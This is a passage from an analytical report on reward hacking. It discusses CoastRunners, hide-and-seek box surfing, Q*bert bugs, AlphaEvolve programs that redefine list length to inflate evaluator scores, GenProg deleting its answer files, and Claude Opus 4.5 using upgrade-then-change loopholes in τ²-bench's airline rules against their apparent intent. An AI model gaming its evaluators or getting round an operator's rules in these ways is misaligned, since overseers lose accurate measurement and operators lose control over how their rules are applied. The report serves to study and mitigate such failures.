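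Whether a strategy counts as hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. In the invented race, circling earns 0 on the wanted measure. It counts as hacking compared with a slow finisher, who earns 6, but not compared with a beginner who never leaves the start and also earns 0.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the definition to limit the damage. They prove that a policy's improvement in true reward over the base policy is at least

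(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here r is the correlation, and G is the improvement in the proxy. G and the true improvement are both measured in average reward per step, in standard deviations under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and G is 1.5. If χ² is 4, the true improvement is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38. If χ² is 9, the formula gives (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, or about −0.38, which guarantees no improvement. The formula also applies only if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, so it guarantees nothing about circling the lagoon if no human player ever did that.

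The practical advice is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an agent departs from ordinary behaviour. With the best version of this penalty, the traffic agent roughly halved the base policy's loss and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. A penalty on individual actions, which is closer to common practice with language models, was less reliable. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, it did not improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller insulin doses add up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels worked much better.

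Such a penalty would also discourage move 37. AlphaGo chose a move that it estimated a human would play with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If we treat the move as a single decision, with human play as the base policy, χ² is about 9,999 and its square root is about 100. But Laidlaw and colleagues multiply that root by a factor proportional to √(1 − r²). When the reward is exactly what the designer wants, the correlation r is 1 and the penalty disappears. Their method would therefore let an agent depart from human play without penalty in Go. It would restrain the agent in CoastRunners, but only if somebody knew the correlation was imperfect.

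### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent treat its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret that reward in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The paper compares this to conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

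In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will travel over grass and dirt. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot should treat both rewards as equally plausible. When it later meets lava, it can plan cautiously and go around. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way avoided the lava, while robots that took the reward literally drove through it.

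The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. More precisely, the probability that a designer chooses a given reward is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the true value of the behaviour it produces in that environment and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. The agent combines this probability with its prior beliefs about what designers want.

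Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the boat as a failure of the kind they hope to reduce, but the score did not produce good behaviour even in the game where OpenAI trained the agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the designer could have chosen either the game score, which leads to circling, or a reward for finishing. Let β be 3. If the designer wants the boat to race, finishing is worth 1 and circling 0, so the probability of choosing the score is e⁰/(e⁰ + e³), or about 5%. If the designer wants points, finishing is worth 1 and circling 1.2, so the probability is e³·⁶/(e³·⁶ + e³), or about 65%. An agent that initially considered both aims equally likely would now be about 93% confident that the designer wanted points, so it would keep circling.

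The inference improves if the agent knows that the designer was imagining a course without a lagoon. On such a course, both rewards lead to finishing, so the agent can't tell from the choice of score which aim the designer had. A cautious agent that compares worst cases would then finish, because finishing is worth 1 under either explanation and circling might be worth 0. The actual design error was much like this, since OpenAI's researchers had assumed that scoring meant racing. But somebody would have had to tell the agent about that assumption, and anyone who had noticed it could have changed the reward instead.

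### What the designer still has to supply

All three approaches depend on the true aim or on assumptions about it. Skalse and colleagues' definition compares the proxy with a true reward, so somebody has to supply both. Laidlaw and colleagues' approach requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward, and a sensible base policy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what inverse reward design takes as known: the stated reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce. The agent also needs prior beliefs about possible true rewards.

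This is less of a problem when the aim is easy to measure. Samvelyan and colleagues had already defined success as winning battles, so they could compare the shaped reward with the win rate and see when the two diverged. Finishing a boat race is also easy to detect, and OpenAI's researchers could have measured it from the start, but they had no reason to until they saw the agent circling.

Experiments on reward hacking usually include a true reward for the same reason. The cleaning-gridworld study builds in a known gap between its proxy and its true reward, so it can measure exactly how well a remedy works. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty size, which they could identify only because they could measure the true reward. Their language-model experiment had no true reward, so they used a larger model's scores instead. In other experiments they trained a policy directly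 on the true reward, but they did not train one on these scores because they found that the scores could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

A designer might try to account for uncertainty about the true aim. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. This protects against more mistakes than relying on a single proxy, but the designer still must choose how strong a correlation to assume.

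Another option is to have people judge behaviour as it appears. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat, and they were probably right, since anyone watching can see that it isn't racing. They also suggested training the agent on many similar games so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish, but warned that such inferences can be wrong in a new setting. An agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were much higher.

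Human judges can also be wrong about what they see. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

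## Hide-and-seek and Q*bert: strategies that depend on faults in the program

AlphaGo and the CoastRunners boat both played games that worked as intended. Other agents have succeeded because of a fault in the program. Game designers often reject strategies that rely on bugs, but they accepted skiing in *Tribes*. In 2019 a group at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and both accepted and rejected strategies that relied on the same fault.

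### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied how far competition alone would push agents to invent new strategies. They put two teams of one to three agents in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock the object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

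Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned a reward. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if all were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside a square 18 metres across. They earned nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

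The teams trained by playing each other, so a good strategy on one side gave the other side a new problem to solve. They went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers pushed ramps against the forts and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
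5. After 380 million games in all, seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the forts, which the researchers called box surfing.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million games.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the ramps were far away and locked and the seekers seemed to have no other tools. OpenAI wrote in its post that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

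### Running away, surfing boxes and removing ramps

According to Dharna and colleagues, the floor in early versions of the arena had no edge. Hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall, then running backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then put walls around the arena and penalised agents for leaving it. Baker and colleagues saw similar behaviour in later tests without those walls. With one agent on each team, the hider ran away behind a box, and the agents never got past the second stage.

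Box surfing is possible because the "move" action in hide-and-seek applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not it is on the ground, without pushing anything the other way. Grabbing a box attaches it to the agent, so an agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves takes the box along. A person walks by pushing backwards against the ground, so if he stood on a crate and pulled at it, his feet would push it the opposite way and it would stay where it was.

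The seekers still had to get onto a box, and boxes were too high to climb without a ramp. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, but the seekers could still climb them. They dragged a box to a locked ramp, walked up the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it away.

Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator. The fault seems to lie in the rule OpenAI chose for moving its agents, since the simulator correctly calculated the effect of such a force. It still fits this report's definition of a bug, because OpenAI's researchers had not meant agents to be able to move boxes while standing on them.

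Hiders also found a way to get rid of ramps. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator failed to keep the ramp and the wall apart, and the ramp went through to where seekers couldn't reach it. The simulator evidently didn't prevent this, although Quanta Magazine reported that it prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. Hiders who could do this every time would have been safe from surfing, because seekers need a ramp to get onto a box. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside, so the trick would reduce the hiders' reward there.

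### Whether box surfing can be both emergent and unwanted

The researchers closed off the endless floor but left box surfing possible, and counted it among their six emergent strategies. Near the end of the paper, they cite both surfing and running away as examples of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and they call for research into environments without "these unwanted behaviors". Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did".

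Both labels can be right because the paper makes two claims. One is that competition can keep producing new strategies without anyone rewarding them individually. Surfing is good evidence for this because the seekers used it to get around a defence that looked complete, and the hiders then found an answer to it. Running away is useless as evidence for this claim because the seekers could not respond and the competition stopped.

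The other claim is that such competition can lead to skills relevant to people in the physical world, such as using tools. Surfing is no evidence for that, because nobody could ride a real box this way. The sixth stage is doubtful evidence too. Locking a box is ordinary, but the hiders needed to lock all of them only because seekers could surf. All six stages therefore support the first claim, but only the first four clearly support the second. Quanta Magazine didn't make this distinction when it praised surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined.

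A game designer would also ask whether opponents can respond. The hiders could counter surfing by locking every box, but not reliably. Teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence. Three hiders locked 36% more boxes than a single hider. If people had been playing, a designer might have kept surfing and lengthened the preparation time.

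In another experiment in the paper, the agents surprised the researchers without exploiting a fault. Seekers earned reward only by collecting food, and hiders by keeping it from them. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Children would probably call this cheating, since the head start is meant for hiding, not for attacking the seekers. The researchers called it "extremely efficient and effective" and presented it as further evidence that competition produces complex behaviour. They evidently cared more about whether a strategy respected physics than about whether it was fair, which makes sense when no person loses.

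### Two ways to score in Q*bert

Agents also find faults in commercial games that people have played for decades. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games using an evolution strategy, a simpler method than the reinforcement learning in the earlier cases. A neural network chose joystick movements from the screen image. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the network with small random changes, let each copy play, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the network for the next round. As with CoastRunners, training relied only on the game's score.

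In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies chase him. Each cube changes colour when he lands on it, and he completes the level by changing them all. One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent could keep repeating this.

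Another agent completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the cubes started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. They called it a bug, but did not use that word for the strategy of luring the enemy.

In the BBC's "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game", Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said of the blinking cubes, "This certainly doesn't look right." He added that he did not know the code of the version the researchers had used, and doubted that the arcade machine would behave the same way. His opinion supports calling the blinking a bug, but he could not speak for the programmers who adapted the game.

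The bug also distorted the researchers' comparison of methods. They tested the final network in 30 games, varying only a short pause at the start, and 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242. Eight scores of about a million would alone bring a 30-game average to about 267,000, so nearly all of the average came from the bug. The best average from a competing method with the same training time was 12,775. Comparing only the two averages would suggest that the simpler method had produced a player twenty times as good.

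Luring the enemy is much more like circling the lagoon. The enemy's pursuit, the points for killing it and the extra lives all appear to work as intended, and the flaw is that a high score doesn't require finishing levels. The researchers helped the agent learn this strategy by letting each attempt continue after its first death, which they did so that it could learn strategies spanning several lives.

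### "Not a bug" to the agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential survey of ways AI systems can go wrong, describes a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a section of memory than the section can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. If the reward is stored there, the agent may be able to change it to an enormous value. The survey argues that such a bug is, to the agent, "simply how the environment works", so using it is as valid as any other way of obtaining reward.

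The first half of this is correct for agents like those in hide-and-seek. In reinforcement learning, the environment determines the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The designers may have had different probabilities in mind, D(s′ | s, a), and a bug is a place where P and D differ. Training uses only what happens under P, so the seekers had no information from which to learn that walking up a ramp was intended physics and moving a box while standing on it was not.

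The word "valid" can mislead in this argument. The strategy is a valid way to obtain reward, but that doesn't make it a valid solution to the designers' problem. The agent's ignorance is a good reason not to blame it, but whether anybody should accept the result is a separate question. Blizzard could likewise take away Ensidia's kill regardless of what the guild had known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes such strategies as failures to meet the designer's intent and recommends testing, formal verification and isolating the agent from its reward signal.

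Players who defend exploits make a similar argument when they say they are only using what is already in the game. The argument is weaker for them because a player can usually tell that a boss should not be stuck in a gate, while an agent trained from scratch can't. The argument therefore excuses the agent completely and leaves all the work to the designers.

An experiment with the shooter *Doom* shows how a strategy that works in the program an agent trained in can be useless in the game it was meant to play. Dharna and colleagues describe how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs and could put out fireballs that had begun to form. These tricks worked in the imitation, but the real game has no such effect, and Ha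 and Schmidhuber warned that a policy of this kind will fail there.

The same behaviour is welcome when the purpose is to find faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of anecdotes, describes a case from 1997 in a section called "Unintended Debugging". A researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The evolved systems got nearly perfect scores almost at once by applying a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing. The systems were no good for stopping real aircraft, but the experience led to early work on using evolution to test software. From the start, EA's hockey researchers wanted their agents to find weaknesses.

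### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues trace their two forms of reward hacking to different faults. The boat and the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover exploited a flawed reward, which designers usually fix by changing it. The box surfers exploited a flaw in the environment. In such cases the reward may be reasonable, and designers usually change the environment instead.

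An agent can be unsafe to train even if its reward is exactly what the designers want, though AlphaGo's success might suggest otherwise. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, one evolved player won many games by immediately making a move very far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited. Winning was the right goal, but the player could achieve it without playing well because the other programs were faulty.

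The researcher Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about a similar case in StarCraft II, from early training runs without the shaped reward that had led to shield farming. The rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the team's software controlled them. The game's own computer player, which was fairly good, then took control again and won the battles for them.

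The team changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the case as a flaw in the environment. They add that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the team had instead penalised agents for handing over control.

This is an odd way to classify a fault, because the label describes the repair. Two teams could see the same agents leave the same area and label the behaviour differently if they fixed it differently, and neither could label it until somebody had fixed it. Running away in hide-and-seek is even harder to classify, because the researchers changed both the walls and the reward. Dharna and colleagues admit that they could easily have put it in the other group, and call the boundary between the groups "necessarily fuzzy".

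A more informative question is whether the strategy would still work if the environment behaved as the researchers intended. If it would, the reward is at fault.

| Strategy | Would it work in the environment the researchers meant to build? | Where the flaw is |
|---|---|---|
| Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners | Yes | Reward |
| Letting StarCraft enemies recover their shields | Yes | Reward |
| Luring the enemy in Q*bert | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Reward |
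| Blinking cubes in Q*bert | Almost certainly not | Environment |
| Box surfing | No | Environment |
| Handing StarCraft battles to the built-in player | No | Environment |
| Running away in hide-and-seek | Unclear | Unclear |

This test doesn't depend on the repair, but it requires knowing what the researchers intended. They probably never considered whether the hide-and-seek floor should end, so the last row has no answer. The result also depends on whose intention counts. StarCraft's makers presumably wanted the built-in player to control units that nobody else was controlling. That behavior became a fault only when researchers wanted to know what their own agents could do.

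*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* describes another helpful feature that the researchers had to remove. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back automatically when attacked, which saves a human player a lot of trouble. The researchers created copies of the units without this behaviour, so that agents would have to order their own attacks.

The choice of repair matters in practice, even if it is a poor basis for a label. Suppose half-trained agents win 10% of their battles and the built-in player would win 70% with the same units. At +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, staying earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and leaving earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A penalty for leaving must exceed 1.2 to make staying better, and the researchers would have to guess that number before knowing how good either side was. Changing the boundary removes the option of leaving whatever the win rates are, but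 it removes only that option. The hide-and-seek agents kept finding faults in the physics after the researchers had closed the endless floor.

### AlphaEvolve and the meaning of length

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for finding new mathematical constructions and algorithms, is a recent example where the reward and the environment are especially hard to separate. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function (code that scores each attempt). Language models then propose changes to the program, and the system builds on the versions that score well. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

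One of them reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." These programs are written in Python, which lets a programmer define a new type of list and choose what length it reports. If an evaluation function rewards a program for finding as many points as possible with some property, it may check the points and then use the list's length to count them. A program could return five valid points in a list that reports its length as a thousand.

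AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, and in this case it didn't need to. The function rewarded greater length, as the mathematician wanted, but relied on the candidate program to measure it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned about a broader version of this problem. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, and an agent that can affect that computation can affect the reward.

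By the test above, this is a flaw in the environment, specifically in the evaluation code, because the mathematician assumed that lists would have their ordinary lengths. Python was working correctly, since custom lengths are a normal feature of the language. The obvious repair is to accept only plain data from the candidate program and do the counting separately.

Similar things happened long before language models could write programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment with GenProg, a system that used simulated evolution to repair faulty software. It scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that program and all the others.

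Bäuerle and colleagues tried to catch such tricks by having a language model check each experiment for known loopholes before it started. They found this useful, but new loopholes still appeared during the search. One mathematician said that when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." Users usually ran a short experiment first, closed any loopholes they found in the results, and started again.

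The argument about the agent's point of view is less convincing here than in hide-and-seek. AlphaEvolve's language models receive a plain-language description of the problem and were trained on a vast amount of Python, so they have plenty of information about what the length of a list is supposed to mean. That doesn't show that a model tried to deceive the evaluator, because the search keeps any change that scores well, whatever led the model to propose it. The mathematician can reject the result either way, because a list of five points is useless to someone who needs a thousand.

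## An airline's booking rules: a loophole scored as failure and praised as problem-solving

AlphaEvolve's trick with list lengths scored well but did not help the mathematician using it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported nearly the opposite. Its new language model, Claude Opus 4.5, found ways to give airline customers the changes they asked for, but the test counted this as failure.

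The test, τ²-bench, comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In its airline section, one language model works as the airline's agent while another plays a customer. The agent receives written booking rules and software tools for looking up and changing reservations. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed the first version, *τ-bench*, to measure how reliably agents follow such rules when they deal with people. They wrote each task so that the rules and the customer's wishes together allowed only one outcome. After the conversation, a program compares the airline's database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

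Checking the final state of the database is quick and needs no human judge, but it mostly ignores how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass after skipping a confirmation that the rules require. An agent that leaves the database in any state other than the expected one fails, however good its reasons.

The software enforces only some of the rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reprints the airline's rulebook, which warns the agent that the program does not check whether a flight change or cancellation is allowed. So the software would have let Opus 4.5 change a ticket even when the stated rules forbade it. In the cases Anthropic describes, the model looked for a loophole in the stated rules instead.

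### Two ways round the rule

The rule at issue is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Basic economy is the cheapest of the airline's three classes. Customers in the other two, economy and business, may change flights if they keep the same origin, destination and type of trip. Under a separate rule, all reservations, "including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", as long as the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip.

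In the example that Anthropic published, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. The model planned the first two steps below, and Anthropic describes the third elsewhere as an optional addition:

1. Upgrade the booking from basic economy to economy. The cabin rule allows this, and the customer pays the difference in price.
2. Change the flights. The booking is now in economy, so the ban on changing basic economy flights no longer seems to apply.
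3. Move the booking back to basic economy.

The rules allow each step on its own, but whether they allow the sequence depends on two phrases that the rulebook doesn't clarify. "Without changing the flights" could describe what a cabin change does, or it could require the customer to keep the same flights. "Basic economy flights" could mean flights that are in basic economy now, or flights that the customer bought as basic economy.

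The third step makes the change free. Suppose basic economy costs $150 and economy $210 on both dates. After the second step, the customer has paid $60 more and holds the ticket that the airline sells to people who want flexibility. After the third, he has the $60 back and has changed the one kind of ticket that the airline says nobody can change. The 2024 rulebook mentioned only that customers must pay for a cabin change. The τ²-bench version added a refund for moving to a cheaper cabin, which makes the third step worth taking.

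The other method was to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The rules allow cancellation on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. If one of these applies, "loophole" is a harsh word. Yao and colleagues use this method in their opening example of good service. A customer asks to change the destination of a basic economy booking that is 21 hours old, and the agent refuses but offers to cancel it and book another. If none of the four grounds applies, the agent breaks a stated rule by cancelling, whether or not rebooking counts as a modification. Anthropic doesn't say which situation its examples involved.

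Reading the rules one step at a time would also let a basic economy customer upgrade to business class, which can always be cancelled, and then cancel for a refund. Anthropic does not report the model doing this. Anyone who could pay the higher fare for a few minutes would avoid the limits on cancelling. This is a good reason to doubt the step-by-step reading, since it leaves two of the airline's restrictions with almost no effect.

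Real airlines differ in how strictly they hold customers to these tickets. American Airlines' *Basic Economy* says customers can't change them, with exceptions such as the first 24 hours. According to NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, United requires customers who want a change to cancel, and gives them partial credit. United also sells the upgrade that was the first step of the model's other route. NerdWallet's *How to Add United Economy Benefits to a Basic Economy Ticket* reports that customers can switch to economy after booking, from $74.50 each way on domestic flights. An upgrade after booking therefore doesn't necessarily defeat an airline's purpose, particularly when the airline sets the price and doesn't offer to reverse the upgrade.

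### The scores before and after correction

Anthropic corrected the airline section and ran three of its models on the original and corrected versions. It published the results in its *System Card* (2025), the document on testing and safety that accompanied the model.

| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
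| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The last column shows the combined effect of several corrections to the tasks and the grading. Anthropic states that the loopholes were only one of the problems it corrected, and it does not say how much of the gain came from each correction. Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, although Anthropic describes the loopholes only in connection with the newer model. If Opus 4.1 never used them, the other corrections raised its score by about 15 points, and they may explain most of Opus 4.5's gain as well. The alternative is that Opus 4.1 also used the loopholes, in which case the behaviour did not begin with Opus 4.5.

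Anthropic also doesn't say how it handled the loopholes. It could have changed the expected outcome so that an upgrade followed by a flight change passes, or rewritten the rules to clearly forbid it. A higher score would show ingenuity in the first case and obedience in the second.

Other people had found plenty of errors in the same tasks, some of which made agents fail for following the rules. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working at Amazon, audited the original τ-bench. In one airline task, the expected outcome included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the rules allow one only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer did not want. A Princeton University site that tracks agents' results has a *Benchmark* page warning of known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The companion *Benchmark* page, for the remaining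 26, mentions answer keys that had the agent cancel flights when the rules forbade it.

The 24 faulty tasks belong to the first version, and Barres and colleagues had revised the tasks for τ²-bench, so nobody should assume that all of these errors survived until Anthropic's test. But τ²-bench had trouble of its own with the simulated customers. Barres and colleagues recorded an error rate of 47% for them in the airline section, including 13% that made the task impossible to complete. (Anthropic also ran the test with an extra instruction aimed at Claude's known failures on it, which is a reason not to compare its scores with those of other companies.)

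Sierra has since adopted many of the corrections. Its *τ³-Bench* announces a new version of the test, which Barres dates on his website to March 18, 2026, with fixes from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. This partly answers the worry about a company correcting a test that its own model had failed, since the test's owner accepted some of the changes and a competitor had found similar faults. The announcement says the updates remove ambiguities and wrong answers, but it doesn't say whether an agent may now upgrade a ticket in order to change it.

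### Failure, insight or something in between

The grade is the least informative judgment on Opus 4.5's use of the loophole. It shows only that the database did not match the expected outcome, and whoever wrote that outcome had presumably not thought of upgrading first. If the rules really permit the upgrade route, the task has two correct outcomes and so fails its designers' own standard, whichever outcome they would have preferred.

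Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the public announcement, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the test counted it as failure because nobody had anticipated it. It presents this as the kind of creative problem-solving that customers had praised. It adds that in other contexts, "finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking", but does not explain what makes this context different. Its example also leaves out the move back to basic economy, and the quoted reasoning mentions that the customer would pay more, so readers saw the version that is easiest to defend.

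Anthropic is more guarded in the system card. It writes that the model exploited loopholes even when this conflicted with the rules' apparent intent, and that it reached an outcome the rules "were designed to prevent", though their wording allowed it. Anthropic credits the model with close reading and a real effort to help, but describes a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. It advises companies to write precise rules and advises against using the airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow rules.

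The two documents report the same facts, but one classifies the strategy by its effect on the customer, while the system card also considers its effect on the rule. The system card is therefore the better guide for a company deciding whether to put such a model on its own service desk, which needs to know how the model will interpret its rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz defends the model in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of the system card. He calls the behaviour "munchkining rather than reward hacking". In role-playing games, a munchkin is a player who uses the written rules to gain every possible advantage. Mowshowitz would expect a human agent who saw the option to do the same, or at least to agree if the customer suggested it. He says airline staff have done it for him. He makes an exception for a model explicitly told to obey the spirit of the rules or to maximise short-term profits. Otherwise,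 he thinks an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule.

He is right that "reward hacking" is the wrong term here, though for a simpler reason than the one he gives. Opus 4.5 lost points by using the loopholes, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which gained points by circling. So a higher score on this test was not what led the model to use the loopholes.

His comparison with human staff is weaker. An airline can tolerate a few sympathetic employees bending a rule, because the rule still applies to most customers. A model that finds the loophole may offer it in every conversation, and Anthropic found that the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during training. The climbing mines in *Deus Ex* raised the same problem of scale.

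### Whose purpose counts

The customer wants to travel on another day. The airline presumably wants some customers to accept a fixed date in return for a low fare, and others to pay more for flexibility. Sierra wants to know whether an agent follows rules. Upgrading and then changing the flight serves the customer, may or may not serve the airline, and spoils Sierra's measurement.

The airline's purpose should count most in judging the agent, because the agent works for the airline and uses its authority to change bookings. But the agent's instructions in the test are to be helpful as well as to follow the rules, so the customer's interests are part of its job too, even when serving them costs the airline money. If a customer can cancel within 24 hours, telling him so is good service, although the airline would earn more if he didn't know.

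On that basis, the first two steps are defensible, because the customer pays the economy fare and receives what economy customers receive. The full sequence, with the move back to basic economy, is much harder to defend, since its only effect is to give the customer something the airline chose not to sell at that price. An interpretivist, who reads rules by their purpose, would probably accept the first two steps but not the full sequence. But this airline is fictional, so it has no managers who could say why they wrote the rule, and a real airline might object to both versions or to neither.

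The rulebook also has a general instruction, which none of the four judgments mentions, that the agent should not provide "procedures not provided by the user or available tools". This counts against the model, because upgrading as a way to change a flight is arguably such a procedure. If the customer had proposed it, the agent would only have had to decide whether to agree, which is the weaker version of Mowshowitz's position. But taken literally, the instruction would also stop the agent from explaining the airline's rules, so it is only weak evidence against the model.

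Cuadron and colleagues found that failures in these tests came mainly from mistaken changes to the database, and they built a safeguard that asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it. This should catch an agent that is about to cancel the wrong flight, but it does not protect the airline from a customer who is getting round a rule, because that customer will confirm every step. The safeguard also reminds the model of the important rules before each change, but repeating the rules would not help much if the model is relying on their existing wording.

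Capable models may also read the same rule and differ on whether to favour the customer or the airline. Mowshowitz reports that when he asked about the case, Opus 4.5's answer treated the decision as difficult but leaned towards helping the customer. The answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline, with increasing confidence in that order. He does not give the wording of the question or say how often he asked it, and a model's answer about a case can differ from its behaviour in one.

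### What a statement of intent changed

Anthropic then stated more explicitly in the rules that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic has not published the exact wording or the number of trials.

Such a sentence couldn't have helped with the hide-and-seek agents, which had no way to read it, so OpenAI's researchers had to build walls and change the reward. An airline can correct a language model by telling it what a rule is for. This is easy to do, so the airline has less excuse for leaving the purpose unstated. Once the model has been given the purpose, its behaviour can't be excused on the ground that it had only the program and the reward to learn from.

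The result shows less about whether the model can work out a rule's purpose on its own. In the reasoning Anthropic published, the model checks the wording of each rule and concludes that the route is legitimate, but does not ask why an airline would forbid changes to its cheapest tickets. It may not have considered the question, or it may have understood the airline's purpose and given the customer's wishes more weight. In the system card, Anthropic says the behaviour appeared to come from empathy, and quotes the words "This is heartbreaking" from the model's reasoning about a customer who had to reschedule after a death in the family. That fits the second explanation, but a sentence in the reasoning is weak evidence of what caused the decision.

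The new wording also stated an intent and extended the ban from direct changes to every path at the same time, so the model might have obeyed the longer ban as literally as the shorter one. A better experiment would add only a reason, such as that basic economy is cheap because the dates are fixed, and leave the model to infer that upgrading and then downgrading defeats the purpose of the rule. If the behaviour still disappeared, the model would have applied that purpose to a case the rule did not mention.

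The difference matters because a longer ban can forbid too much. A ban on "any path to modification" could stop a customer from cancelling within 24 hours and booking again, which the rules allow and Yao and colleagues present as the right answer. The airline would then need to add an exception, and perhaps more after that, as Sniderman found with rules for tic-tac-toe. A model that understood why the airline restricts changes might need fewer exceptions.

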